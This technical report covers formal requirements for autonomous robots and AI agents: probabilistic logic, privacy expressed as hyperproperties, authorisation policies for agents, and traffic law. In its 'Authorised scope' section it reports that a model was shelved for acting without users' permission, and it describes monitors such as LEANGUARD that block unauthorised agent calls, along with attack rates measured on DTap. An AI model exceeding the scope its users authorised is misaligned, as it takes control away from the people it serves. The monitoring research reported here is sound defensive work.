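Suppose a system has a constant probability p of failing in each hour, independently of other hours. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if a test of n hours has no failures, the team can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

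| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one machine running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Testing alone therefore can't establish a rate of one in a billion before release. Even 10,000 robots running day and night would need 34 years, and any change to the software during that time would weaken the evidence from earlier hours. A single failure would raise the testing time needed to about 4.7 billion hours. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since a thousand hours in one quiet flat are weak evidence of how a robot will perform in a house with children and a dog.

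Engineers instead calculate small probabilities from larger ones that they can measure. If two fall detectors each miss one fall in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same fall only once in 10,000 falls. If both rely on cameras and most of their errors happen in the dark, the true figure could be close to one in 100. A model checker can use either assumption but doesn't test it, so confidence in the smaller figure depends on the evidence that the errors are independent.

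### Probabilities in structured English

Mavridou and colleagues added the probability field to FRETISH, FRET's structured English. The robot's rule becomes:

Upon fallen Robot shall with probability >= 0.95 within 2 ticks satisfy reached

They considered three places for the new field. Directly before the response, the probability would apply to a plain statement such as *reached*, which at any given state is simply true or false, so its probability could only be 0 or 1. At the start of the sentence, it would apply to the whole run:

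P≥0.95 [G(fallen → F≤2 reached)]

If only 4% of runs include a fall, a robot satisfies this formula even if it never contacts anybody. If a run includes 20 falls, with a repair after each, a robot with a 0.972 chance of success each time has only a 57% chance of succeeding all 20 times, so it violates the formula. Mavridou and colleagues therefore put the probability field before the timing, so that the probability applies only to what should happen once the condition is met.

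The translation produces formulas in PCTL*, which extends PCTL by allowing any LTL formula inside P. It starts with the timing and response, F≤2 *reached*, and wraps them in P≥0.95. A sentence with no probability field gets P≥1. The algorithm then puts a placeholder in place of this inner formula, so that an existing LTL tool can treat it as a single proposition while adding the condition and scope. At the end, the algorithm restores the inner formula and wraps the result in P≥1:

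P≥1 [G((¬fallen ∧ X fallen) → X P≥0.95 [F≤2 reached]) ∧ (fallen → P≥0.95 [F≤2 reached])]

For a single fall, this is true of the robot that always phones. It would be false if the sentence began with "whenever", because the inner bound would then apply at every state in which the user is on the floor, including the one in which the robot is stuck and has no chance of reaching anybody. People who write "whenever" may well mean an average over all falls, but the formula requires the bound to hold at each of these states separately.

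#### Checking the translation

Mavridou and colleagues proved that the algorithm always terminates and returns a grammatical PCTL* formula. This doesn't prove the formula has the right meaning, so they also ran the random tests described earlier on over 7,000 small Markov chains. The chains loop only at their final states, so a program can list every path. The program finds the expected verdict by keeping the paths that satisfy the sentence without its probability, multiplying the probabilities along the relevant stretch of each, and comparing the result with the bound.

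The tests exposed an error that the researchers say manual inspection could easily have missed. In the early version, a requirement limited to a mode of operation applied only if the mode eventually ended. A rule for the robot's cooking mode, for example, would not have applied to a run in which the cooking never finished.

However, the published procedure compares the bound with each path's probability separately, whereas PCTL* adds up the probabilities of all the paths that satisfy the formula. In the carer example, the two successful paths have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.072, which together exceed 0.95, though neither does alone. Mavridou and colleagues describe no step that adds them, although their program may contain one.

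#### Which requirements it could express

| Source | Requirements | Expressed in FRETISH |
|---|---|---|
| a 2008 survey of industrial requirements | 133 | 108 |
| papers that cite the survey | 199 | 175 |
| a public benchmark set | 38 | 30 |
| a case study at the aerospace company RTX | 21 | 21 |
| total | 391 | 334 |

The total is 85%, but it covers only requirements that PCTL* can express. The researchers excluded those about long-run averages or accumulated totals such as energy use. Most of the failures came from limits that FRET already had. For example, it accepts time windows only if they start at zero, so it can't directly express "between one and four minutes after the fall". A household might want that window so that the user has a minute to cancel the call.

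The RTX case study concerns a perception system for aircraft that taxi, take off and land autonomously. Several sensors, some using neural networks, estimate the same quantity, and a selector combines the estimates. The formulas below leave out the parts for conditions and modes.

| Requirement, shortened | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|
| in ideal conditions, the combined estimate is accurate | P≥1 [accurate] |
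| during automatic take-off, the system detects a runway incursion at the next step | P>0.99 [X detected] |
| after automatic landing, it eventually detects the correct runway exit | P>0.99 [F correct_exit] |
| it detects an incursion before the separation becomes unsafe | P>0.9999 [detected R ¬unsafe] |
| it detects an incursion within 10 steps | P>0.9999 [F≤10 detected] |
| once accurate, the runway detector stays accurate for 10 steps | P>0.99 [G≤10 accurate] |

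In the fourth requirement, the operator R ("release") requires the separation to stay safe up to and including the moment of detection, or forever if there is no detection. A detector that detects nothing therefore satisfies the formula if only one incursion in 20,000 ever leads to an unsafe separation. The fifth requirement closes this gap. The published English for the fourth requirement also differs from the formula, asking for a probability greater than "0.99%" rather than 0.9999. The English is presumably a misprint for 99.99%, but a tool that translates only the structured sentence cannot detect the error.

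Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours over several months discussing with RTX whether the formulas matched the intended meaning. RTX reported that the tool makes PCTL* accessible to engineers with little training in formal methods, but that conditions and modes require more than a novice's intuition. One co-author works at RTX, so this assessment isn't independent.

### When the probabilities are wrong

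The figure of 0.02 for getting stuck might come from a manufacturer's data, an expert's guess or a few hundred trial calls. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that ordinary MDPs require exact probabilities, which people often can't obtain. In an interval model, the engineers give a range for each probability, and the tool calculates the result for the least favourable values in those ranges. Researchers describe this as a game against an adversary called "nature". PRISM and Storm both implement algorithms for such models.

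Suppose the trials show only that a phone attempt succeeds with probability between 0.86 and 0.94 and leaves the robot stuck with probability between 0.01 and 0.04.

| Requirement | Least favourable values | Most favourable values | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.95 within two attempts | 0.946 | 0.987 | undecided |
| at least 0.95 eventually | 0.956 | 0.989 | holds |
| at least 0.99 eventually | 0.956 | 0.989 | fails |

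The first requirement seemed to hold comfortably with the single estimates. With the intervals, the team needs more trials before it can claim this, but it can already reject the third requirement, as long as the intervals are right. Analysis with intervals can be too pessimistic if the probabilities depend on each other. For instance, if calls and texts rely on the same mobile network, their success rates will tend to rise and fall together, and a model that lets each rate vary separately includes combinations that never occur.

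*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) applies intervals to perception errors. The method uses labelled data to estimate how often the perception software gives each output in each true state, with a confidence interval for each estimate. While the system runs, a "shield" tracks the range of beliefs about the true state that fit these intervals and the observations so far. It allows an action only if the action is sufficiently likely to be safe under every one of those beliefs. In four simulated case studies, the method and its variants improved safety over existing shields. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version that samples beliefs does not have that guarantee.

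Estimating the errors separately for each true state keeps the estimates valid when only the frequency of those states changes. If the home-care robot starts spending its evenings in the living room, it will see people sitting down more often, but the chance of mistaking a seated person for a fallen one stays the same. If it moves to a darker home, that chance may change. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee holds only while the true error rates stay within the intervals, so the team would need new labelled data from the darker home to know whether the guarantee still applies.

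## Security and privacy requirements

An adversary can deliberately change the error rates in the previous section, so a security requirement has to specify which adversaries the robot must withstand. Luckcuck notes that security flaws in autonomous systems matter because the systems hold sensitive data and because a security failure can cause a safety failure. For example, if a stranger can switch off the home-care robot's fall detector, the emergency rule can't protect someone who falls.

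### The threat model

A threat model is a description of who the adversary is, what they can observe and what they can control. Without one, the requirement "an outsider can't tell whether the user is at home" has at least four meanings.

| Outsider | Observes | Controls | What must not depend on whether the user is at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| a passer-by | the robot near the window | nothing | the movements visible from the street |
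| somebody watching the internet connection | the size and timing of encrypted messages | nothing | the size and timing of messages |
| the company that hosts the robot's data | the contents of messages | its own replies | the contents, whatever the company replies |
| a guest with the robot's app | the app's responses | the commands the guest sends | the responses, for every series of commands |

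Encrypting every message hides its contents, but a robot that sends messages only when the user is at home still violates the second version. To satisfy the first version, the robot might have to move around an empty flat, and many households would rather accept the risk.

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner et al., 2014) gives the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero. Its output is the same for every secret, so it is secure against somebody who sees only the output, but it may be insecure against somebody who can also measure how long it runs.

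Rules about the order of events need only an ordinary temporal logic, whereas rules about secrecy or an intruder's abilities need stronger ones.

### Rules about order

"Authenticate before reading data" is an instance of the precedence pattern, ¬read W authenticated. But the formula is probably too weak, because one login permits reading forever. The past-time operator "since" helps here. φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at some moment up to now and φ has been true ever since. The improved rule is:

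□(read → (¬logged_out S authenticated))

The formula still doesn't specify who logged in or whose data they read. For a household with two carers, an engineer can write one copy of the formula for each carer. An online shop with a million customers needs a language with variables to require that the customer who logs in owns the record.

### Secrecy as a comparison of runs

A HyperLTL formula starts with quantifiers, ∀π ("for every run π") or ∃π ("for some run π"), that name the runs being compared. The rest is an LTL formula in which each proposition carries the name of a run. For example, traffic_π is true when the robot is sending data in run π. The temporal operators move along all the named runs together, one step at a time.

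For the observer of the internet connection, "the view does not depend on the private input" becomes:

∀π ∀π′. □(command_π ↔ command_π′) → □(traffic_π ↔ traffic_π′)

Any two runs with the same outside commands must produce the same traffic. The formula omits the private input, whether the user is at home, so the traffic must match even if the runs differ in that input. The formula also covers the timing of messages if each step lasts a second, but not if each step is one message. Security researchers call this kind of requirement observational determinism, although Clarkson and colleagues' version compares the outside inputs only at the first step.

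*A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) points out that putting ∀π in front of any LTL formula makes it a HyperLTL formula. A team can therefore write its rules about secrecy and about the order of events in one language. Not every HyperLTL formula can be translated into LTL, as an example with four simple robots shows. The robots receive no commands, and in each run the user is either at home the whole time or away the whole time.

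| Robot | User at home | User away | Satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always sending | always sending | yes |
| B | silent | silent | yes |
| C | always sending | silent | no |
| D | either, at random | either, at random | no |

The secrecy requirement can't be expressed as a condition on single traces, in LTL or any other logic about single traces. Suppose there were a condition φ such that a robot satisfies the requirement exactly when all its traces satisfy φ. Robots A and B satisfy the requirement, so all their traces satisfy φ. D's traces are those of A and B combined, which cover the four possible combinations of home or away with sending or silent, so they all satisfy φ too. But D violates the requirement, because it sends data in some runs and not in others.

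The argument also works for C, whose two traces are among the four and whose traffic reveals exactly whether the user is at home. It therefore holds even if one objects that D gives nothing away because its traffic is random.

To accept D and reject C, an engineer can use a weaker requirement called generalized noninterference:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. □(home_π″ ↔ home_π) ∧ □(traffic_π″ ↔ traffic_π′)

For any two runs, there must be a third with the private input of the first and the traffic of the second. D satisfies this because it has all four combinations, but C doesn't because it has no run in which the user is at home and the robot is silent.

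The right formula depends on who settles the random choice. According to *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013), observational determinism assumes an attacker who can choose any implementation of the design. If D is a design that leaves the choice open and a programmer later implements it as C, D satisfies generalized noninterference but C violates it. An engineer who proves this weaker formula for a design has to prove it again for the finished program. Observational determinism doesn't have this problem, because implementing a design this way only removes runs, which can't create a new pair that differs.

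Generalized noninterference also ignores probabilities. If D sent data in 99% of the runs with the user at home and 1% of the runs with the user away, all four combinations would still occur, but an observer could guess with 99% accuracy whether the user was home. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) uses PHyperLTL, a logic that can express noninterference for probabilistic systems.

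Absolute secrecy would also forbid the robot's most important function. A robot that calls for help over the internet after a fall reveals that somebody is at home. Clarkson and colleagues discuss a similar case, a password checker that has to reveal whether a password is correct. Their solution, called declassification, is to compare only runs that agree on the information the system may reveal:

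∀π ∀π′. □((command_π ↔ command_π′) ∧ (emergency_π ↔ emergency_π′)) → □(traffic_π ↔ traffic_π′)

They also show how to limit how much information a system reveals. For a deterministic program whose secret is equally likely to have any of its possible values, a limit of *n* bits means that among any 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same outside inputs, at least two produce the same output.

### What an observer knows

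Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, states secrecy more directly. K[host] φ means that the hosting company knows φ. It is true at a moment if φ is true at every moment, in any possible run, at which the company would have made the same observations so far. Suppose the robot's camera can see into the bedroom, and the company receives messages based on what it sees. A privacy requirement might be:

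□(¬emergency → (¬K[host] in_bedroom ∧ ¬K[host] ¬in_bedroom))

Outside emergencies, the company must never know whether the user is in the bedroom. The formula must rule out knowing that the user is there and knowing that the user is not there, because learning of the user's absence is also a disclosure.

K covers everything the company could work out from its observations and the set of possible runs, even if nobody there ever tries, whereas the B operator for agent programs looks up a stored belief. But K requires certainty, so a company that is 99% sure the user is in the bedroom doesn't "know" it.

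The set of possible runs therefore needs more care than in a safety proof. Adding impossible runs to a model can only make □ ¬collision harder to prove, so engineers often add them to be cautious. But extra runs can make an observer seem more ignorant than they are. Suppose the real robot enters the bedroom only when the user calls it from there, but the model also lets it enter uncalled. An observer who receives a message that the robot is in the bedroom can infer that the user called it from there, but that inference is not valid in the model.

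Engineers don't always need a separate logic for requirements about knowledge. Clarkson and colleagues also define HyperCTL*, a branching-time extension of HyperLTL, and report that it can express everything epistemic temporal logic can.

### What an intruder can force

"No intruder can force the door open" is about ability. In CTL, AG ¬open would forbid the door to open for anyone, including the user. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) replaces CTL's path quantifiers with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of parties. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ◇ φ means that the parties in A have a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever everybody else does. With nobody in the brackets, the operator means "on every path", like CTL's A. The requirement is then:

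⟨⟨⟩⟩ □(¬open → ¬⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩ ◇ open)

Whenever the door is shut, the intruder has no strategy that is sure to open it. Without "¬open →", the formula would be false as soon as the user opened the door to a friend, because the intruder's goal of an open door would already be met.

The modeller has to decide who counts as a party. Suppose the robot can unlock the door and its program does so for anybody who asks. If the model treats the robot as a free party, the robot could refuse, so the intruder has no guaranteed strategy and the formula is true, even though the real robot would let the intruder in. The model therefore has to include the robot's actual program as a fixed part. The user, however, is free to refuse, so the formula is still true of a system in which a stranger persuades the user to open the door. A household worried about this needs a further requirement, such as a check of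 the visitor's identity.

The model should also let the intruder's strategies depend only on what the intruder can observe. Otherwise, "enter the right code" counts as a strategy even if the intruder doesn't know the code, and every keypad lock fails the requirement. Restricting strategies this way can make ATL undecidable, however. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021) introduces a logic for comparing runs and reasoning about strategies, which suits requirements that combine ability and secrecy, such as "no guest has a way of making the app reveal where the user is".

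### Planning a private route

When robotics researchers study secrecy, they mostly study opacity, which means that an observer can't be sure of a secret because another run would have looked the same. The overview *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026) reports that opacity is widely used in research on planning for autonomous robots. In *Hyperproperties for Robotics* (2019), Wang, Nalluri and Pajic used HyperLTL to plan routes for a simulated robot on a grid with obstacles, where the observer sees only which row the robot is in. In the first task, the robot hides where it started, so the planner looks for two runs that reach the goal with the same actions and the same sequence of rows but start in different cells. In the second, the robot hides its route, so the two runs start together and take different paths through the same rows. On one of the resulting routes, the robot waits in the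 bottom row for two steps so that the alternative can catch up.

Wang and colleagues turned each problem into a logical formula and gave it to Z3, an automatic solver, on one processor core.

| Grid | Time horizon | Hiding the start | Hiding the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 20 steps | 0.14 s | 0.12 s |
| 20 × 20 | 40 steps | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 40 × 40 | 80 steps | 30 s | 24 s |
| 60 × 60 | 120 steps | 382 s | 191 s |

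With cells 20 cm wide, the largest grid would cover a flat measuring 12 by 12 metres. Six minutes of planning might be acceptable for a route planned overnight, but it is far too slow for a robot that has to replan whenever somebody walks past. The guarantee is also modest, because it gives the observer one alternative to consider, which may be an adjacent cell.

In *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties for Signal Temporal Logics* (2025), Zhao, Ye and colleagues extended this kind of planning to continuous motion and stated the threat model explicitly. The intruder knows how the robot moves and what its task is, and sees its exact position at every step, but doesn't know its control strategy. In simulation, the robot collects packages from two warehouses and delivers them to one of three destinations, one of which is secret. On the route the planner found, the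 robot could still be heading somewhere else four steps before it reaches the secret destination. In a second case, three of four destinations remained plausible. Zhao and colleagues give no running times.

Both studies look for a single private route, so their formulas begin with ∃. A robot that can also take revealing routes still satisfies such a formula, so the user gets privacy only if the robot follows the planned route. The intruder must also not know how the planner chooses routes, because an intruder who could predict the choice would know that the alternative run wasn't the real one.

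Zhao and colleagues also plan for the opposite requirement, that a drone watching the robot must be able to tell two steps ahead that the robot is heading for a particular place. A care robot may need to meet both requirements, since its user should be able to see where it is going but an outsider shouldn't.

### Authorised scope

The usual security requirement for a software agent is that it stay within its authorised scope. This can be written as □(act → authorised), which any LTL tool can handle, but *authorised* is hard to define. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, CNA).

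Suppose a user tells an agent to book a train to Leeds for under £60. Cedar, a language for authorisation policies that *AutoCedar* (2026) describes, requires the author of a rule to name who acts, what they do and what they do it to, followed by any conditions. A simplified rule for the booking might be:

permit (travel_agent, pay, rail_ticket) when price < 60 unless revoked

This leaves open whether the agent may store the user's card for next time, open an account with the rail company, or pay again because the first payment seemed to fail. The agent might also hand the job to a second agent, and the user may not have meant the permission to extend that far. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a policy language in which a decision can depend on events that cross from one agent to another.

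A very narrow definition makes the agent stop at every small obstacle. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the trade-off as one between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness".

### A policy language for software agents

Policy languages for agents differ in what a rule contains. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule combines a triggering event, some conditions and the actions to take when the conditions hold. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes entire sequences of tool calls (requests by the agent to use a program or service). The agent may make a call only if its previous calls, followed by the new one, could begin an allowed sequence. Sapien can also pass a condition in plain English to a language model, which helps with vague conditions but makes the verdict depend on a model again.

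Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their policies in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A policy has three kinds of rule. A *permit* allows a class of actions, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* blocks an action outright. The monitor lets a call through only if:

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (nothing went wrong in evaluating the rules)

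LEANGUARD considers only the rules that apply to the call. The last condition matters because of negation. If a record is missing, a carelessly written program might treat "the account is frozen" as false, and therefore "the account is not frozen" as true. LEANGUARD refuses the call instead.

Rules can refer to the past with the operators PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE, and can restrict them to a time window or to events about the same customer, conversation or order. One requirement for an online shop is that the customer must have confirmed the exact exchange the agent proposes, and each confirmation works only once. In the notation used above, this is roughly:

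□(exchange(x) → (¬used(x) S confirmed(x)))

Here *used(x)* means that an earlier exchange has relied on the confirmation. The value of *confirmed(x)* comes from a record outside the agent's control, which the customer creates on a trusted screen, so the agent can't make it true by claiming that the customer agreed.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's verdicts match the temporal-logic meaning of the rules. The proof guarantees compliance only if the records are accurate and every call that matters goes through the monitor.

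The monitor was tested with 45 rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, using five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the policy and changed something. With it they made none, as expected if the monitor works. Task success was 72.7% without the monitor and 70.9% with it when the agents received an explanation of each refusal. The two versions of the monitor, with and without explanations, stopped 1,702 calls in total. Authorisation problems were the largest category, with 572 calls, including 338 changes that the customer hadn't confirmed.

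A more informative check used a language model to judge whether the agents had broken the benchmark's *written* policy, parts of which the researchers hadn't formalised. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the monitor and 6.5% with it. Some of these flags may be mistakes, since the judge was one of the tested models and also graded its own conversations. But an agent can comply with every formal rule and still break the written policy if the formal definition of *authorised* is incomplete.

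Another test, on the DTap benchmark, shows the effect of a narrow definition. The policy let the agents read a customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attempts to make the agents misbehave fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on legitimate telecom tasks, which required no changes, stayed the same.

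## Requirements from law and regulation

Engineers who formalise a statute can't change its text, whereas an authorisation policy's author can rewrite the policy if it proves too narrow. The courts also have the last word on what the statute means. Lawmakers write for people, who fill gaps in the text with common sense. So the engineers have to choose one reading, and their choice can determine whether a vehicle counts as law-abiding.

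### Three Rules of the Air

In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues looked for evidence that a drone's control program decides as a licensed pilot should. They used the three passages already mentioned from the UK's Rules of the Air, which cover head-on approaches, turns near an aerodrome, and taxiing. They chose the first two partly because those rules can conflict. If another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome, one rule requires a right turn and the other a left turn.

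Their first model, written for the model checker SPIN, had four parts: an executive that directs the flight, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The sensor unit and the navigation manager raise alerts at arbitrary moments, so the model needs no sky or weather. The formulas for the two rules, with shorter names, are:

□(approaching → right)

□((change_heading ∧ near_aerodrome ∧ ¬told_otherwise ∧ ¬approaching) → ¬right)

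Webster and colleagues added the term ¬approaching, which isn't in the aerodrome rule as they quote it, so that the head-on rule takes priority. Otherwise, no drone could satisfy both formulas when the two rules conflict. SPIN confirmed in milliseconds that the model satisfied all three rules.

The formulas also leave out some of the law's wording. The head-on rule applies only if the approach is "approximately" head-on and there is "danger of collision", but the formulas use the single term *approaching* for both conditions. The term *told_otherwise* stands for ground signals, the pattern of traffic and a controller's instructions. The proof doesn't cover how the drone recognises any of these.

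Webster and colleagues then wrote the executive as an agent program with 44 plans and restated the rules as formulas about the agent's beliefs. The new aerodrome formula has no exception for approaching aircraft. The agent can still satisfy both formulas because the program now sets the priority instead of the formula, and the agent deals with an approaching aircraft before it considers changing heading. When the researchers removed this priority, the drone started to turn right and then turned left to navigate, and the model checker found the fault.

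A good pilot must sometimes break the head-on rule. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn would make a collision more likely. Webster and colleagues gave the agent plans for this case, but it then no longer satisfied the original formula. They replaced that formula with three, for an oncoming pilot who intends to go left, intends to go right, or has unknown intentions. The agent satisfied all three. They think this doesn't really conflict with the Rules of the Air, since all the rules are subject to "airmanship", the judgement expected of a pilot. That seems right, but the new formulas depend on the engineers' idea of airmanship, so a regulator would have to approve that idea as well as the proof.

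### Making road rules measurable

Road rules have more exceptions. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, worked on German rules for dual carriageways in three steps:

1. Split the rule into a premise and a conclusion. If it has no premise, start with "always".
2. Find the exceptions and add their negations to the premise.
3. Break the premise and conclusion into propositions that a program can evaluate.

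German law bans overtaking on the right, but it makes exceptions for lanes that branch off, acceleration lanes, dense traffic, and roads in built-up areas other than motorways. The result is:

□((¬diverging_lane ∧ ¬acceleration_lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built_up ∨ motorway)) → ¬pass_on_right)

*pass_on_right* stands for a sequence in which the car is behind another, then to its right, then in front. Without the inner brackets, the usual order of operations would make the premise true on every motorway, and the exception for dense traffic would no longer apply there.

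The third step requires numbers and definitions that the statute often doesn't supply.

| Legal wording | Measurable version | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| overtaking | passing a vehicle, with or without returning to the original lane | a court ruling of 1968 |
| a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle being overtaken | at least 10 km/h faster | a court ruling on lorries, which Esterle and colleagues also applied to cars |
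| traffic from behind is not "endangered" | the car keeps a safe distance from its new follower | Rizaldi and colleagues |
| dense traffic | at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres | Esterle and colleagues' own setting |
| a driver being overtaken must not speed up | the car accelerates at no more than 0.5 m/s² | Esterle and colleagues' own setting |

Rizaldi and colleagues' definition of "endangered" covers only one kind of danger, a collision with the car behind. It doesn't cover, for example, a motorcyclist who swerves in fright even though the gap was long enough. They verified their calculation of a safe distance with a theorem prover, but that proof can't show that a court would accept a safe distance as the whole meaning of "endangered".

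Manas and colleagues describe similar work by Maierhofer and colleagues, who formalised German motorway rules in temporal logic and later used MTL for right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions. They add that STL's margins are useful for terms such as "sufficient" distance, although somebody still has to choose the threshold.

Formalising a statute can also reveal a defect in it. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues point out that the regulations don't make either rule an exception to the other, and they ask lawmakers to clarify this.

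#### How much of the code becomes a formula

A report in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022) describes a larger project, in which Westhofen and colleagues worked with a manufacturer, a law firm and a software company on the German rules for motorway driving. They found over 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms. The formulas needed more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of these could not be completely formalised, about half of them because they are vague legal concepts. But the incomplete terms appear in many rules, so only 62% of the 111 formalisations were complete.

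For vague terms, Westhofen and colleagues wrote two versions of a rule, one for detecting clear compliance and one for detecting clear violations. The German distance rule requires a driver to "generally" leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle in front. No complete list of exceptions exists, but vehicles in a convoy are one, and vehicles moving off after a queue may be another.

| Situation | Verdict |
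|---|---|
| the car is not in a convoy and leaves enough room | complies |
| the car is not in a convoy, leaves too little room and is moving faster than 10 m/s | violates |
| the car is not in a convoy, leaves too little room and is moving at 5 m/s | undecided |

Undecided cases can go to a lawyer, which seems better than using a single threshold that gives a confident verdict in every case. But this approach suits testing more than driving, because a car in traffic has to act even when the verdict is undecided. A car designed to be cautious could use the compliance version as its requirement and leave enough room at any speed.

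### Violations in recorded traffic

Esterle and colleagues formalised six rules and checked them against recordings of real drivers in the INTERACTION dataset. The recordings came from a merging area in Germany and another on a Chinese motorway.

| Rule | Violations in Germany | Violations in China |
|---|---|---|
| merge in turn | about 1% of vehicles | over 2% of vehicles |
| keep a safe distance from the car in front | about 8% of the time | about 4% of the time |
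| keep a safe distance from the car behind when changing lane | about a quarter of lane changes | about a quarter of lane changes |

Drivers in the Chinese recording also violated the rule on overtaking speed much more often. These figures could result from bad driving or faulty formulas, and for several of them there is at least some reason to suspect the formula.

One problem is that the researchers applied German rules to drivers in China, who don't have to obey them. They say different regulations may explain the difference in overtaking.

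The distance formula is also stricter than the law. The statute requires a sufficient distance "as a rule", but the formula has no premise and so applies at every moment. If someone cuts in front of a careful driver, that driver violates the formula until the gap opens up again. The violation rate also depends on the parameters. Esterle and colleagues found far more distance violations than an earlier study and attribute this to their including a reaction time of one second. A different reaction time would change the violation rate even if people drove the same way.

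The figure for lane changes is harder to dismiss. Drivers may well take this risk routinely, or the formula may require a larger gap than a court would. The recordings include no legal verdicts, so they don't show which explanation is right.

Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate near 100% would probably indicate an error in the formula, and the recordings did help them find errors in their propositions. But a low rate doesn't prove that a formula is good. The premise of the rule on safe lane changes is true only at the moment of a lane change, so violations make up a tiny share of the whole recording. The problem appears only when violations are counted as a share of the moments when the rule applies. A better test would be to have lawyers judge a sample of the flagged and unflagged cases. Esterle and colleagues leave the check by legal experts and the search for false alarms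 and missed violations to future work.

### Why a duty differs from a necessity

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that temporal logic alone is unsuitable for reasoning about duties. In temporal logic, □p implies p, because whatever is always true is true now. If □ meant "it is obligatory that", every duty would be fulfilled, yet drivers often breach their duties. A breach would be written □p ∧ ¬p, which is a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The logic therefore can't be used to determine what a driver must do after a breach. Laws often impose duties of this kind, such as requiring a driver who hits a parked car to leave contact details.

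In standard deontic logic, "obligatory" does not imply "true". In the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, Diogo Sasdelli explains that something is obligatory in this logic if it is true in every ideal world, where nobody breaches a norm. But ideal worlds contain no damaged parked cars, so they don't show what a driver should do after hitting one. The logic also permits odd inferences such as Ross's paradox, in which "you ought to post the letter" implies "you ought to post the letter or burn it".

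#### Duties from a tree of choices

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use dominance act utilitarianism (DAU), a logic developed by John Horty that derives an agent's duties from the choices open to it. In their example, a car behind a slower one on a two-lane road can stay there or pull out into the opposite lane. If it pulls out, it has a second choice. This report adds values to the example for illustration.

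| First choice | Second choice | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay behind | – | a slow, safe journey | 3 |
| pull out | return within two steps | a safe journey after a risk | 2 |
| pull out | remain in the opposite lane | a head-on collision | 0 |

Each row is a *history*, a complete course of events. Each action leaves only some histories possible. One action dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other drivers do, and an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The car ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

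At the first choice, staying behind has a value of 3 and pulling out has a value of at most 2. Staying behind is the only optimal action, so the car ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, returning has a value of 2 at the second choice and remaining has a value of 0, so the car now ought to return within two steps. This second duty follows from the values and needs no separate rule. An LTL monitor for □ in_lane would report only that the formula is false.

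However, the results depend heavily on the values. Suppose passing is worth 4 if an oncoming driver turns off the road and 0 if not. Neither action now dominates the other, so both are optimal, and the car has no duty to stay in its lane. This is true even if oncoming drivers almost never turn off, because dominance does not depend on probabilities.

In DAU, anything that all optimal actions guarantee also counts as a duty. If staying behind always uses less than a certain amount of battery power, using less than that amount becomes a duty. Ross's paradox remains as well, since a car that ought to stay in its lane also ought to "stay in its lane or hit a cyclist". An engineer would have to sort the useful duties from the rest.

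### RSS as a set of duties

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied DAU to RSS, Mobileye's rules for driverless cars. They added a sixth rule, from the text of the original RSS paper, to the five already described. Under this rule, a car changing lanes shouldn't wait forever for a perfect gap. They left out the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents where possible because they found them too vague to formalise. Formalising the remaining rules exposed difficulties in some of them.

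Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express the first rule as a duty to refrain from *deliberately* hitting anyone from behind. The more obvious duty, to see to it that the car doesn't hit anyone from behind, can't be fulfilled if a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of the car. In this logic an agent brings something about deliberately only if its action guarantees the result and the result wasn't inevitable anyway. The duty therefore lapses once a collision is unavoidable, even if the car's own earlier mistake made it so, and engineers have to investigate separately how the situation arose.

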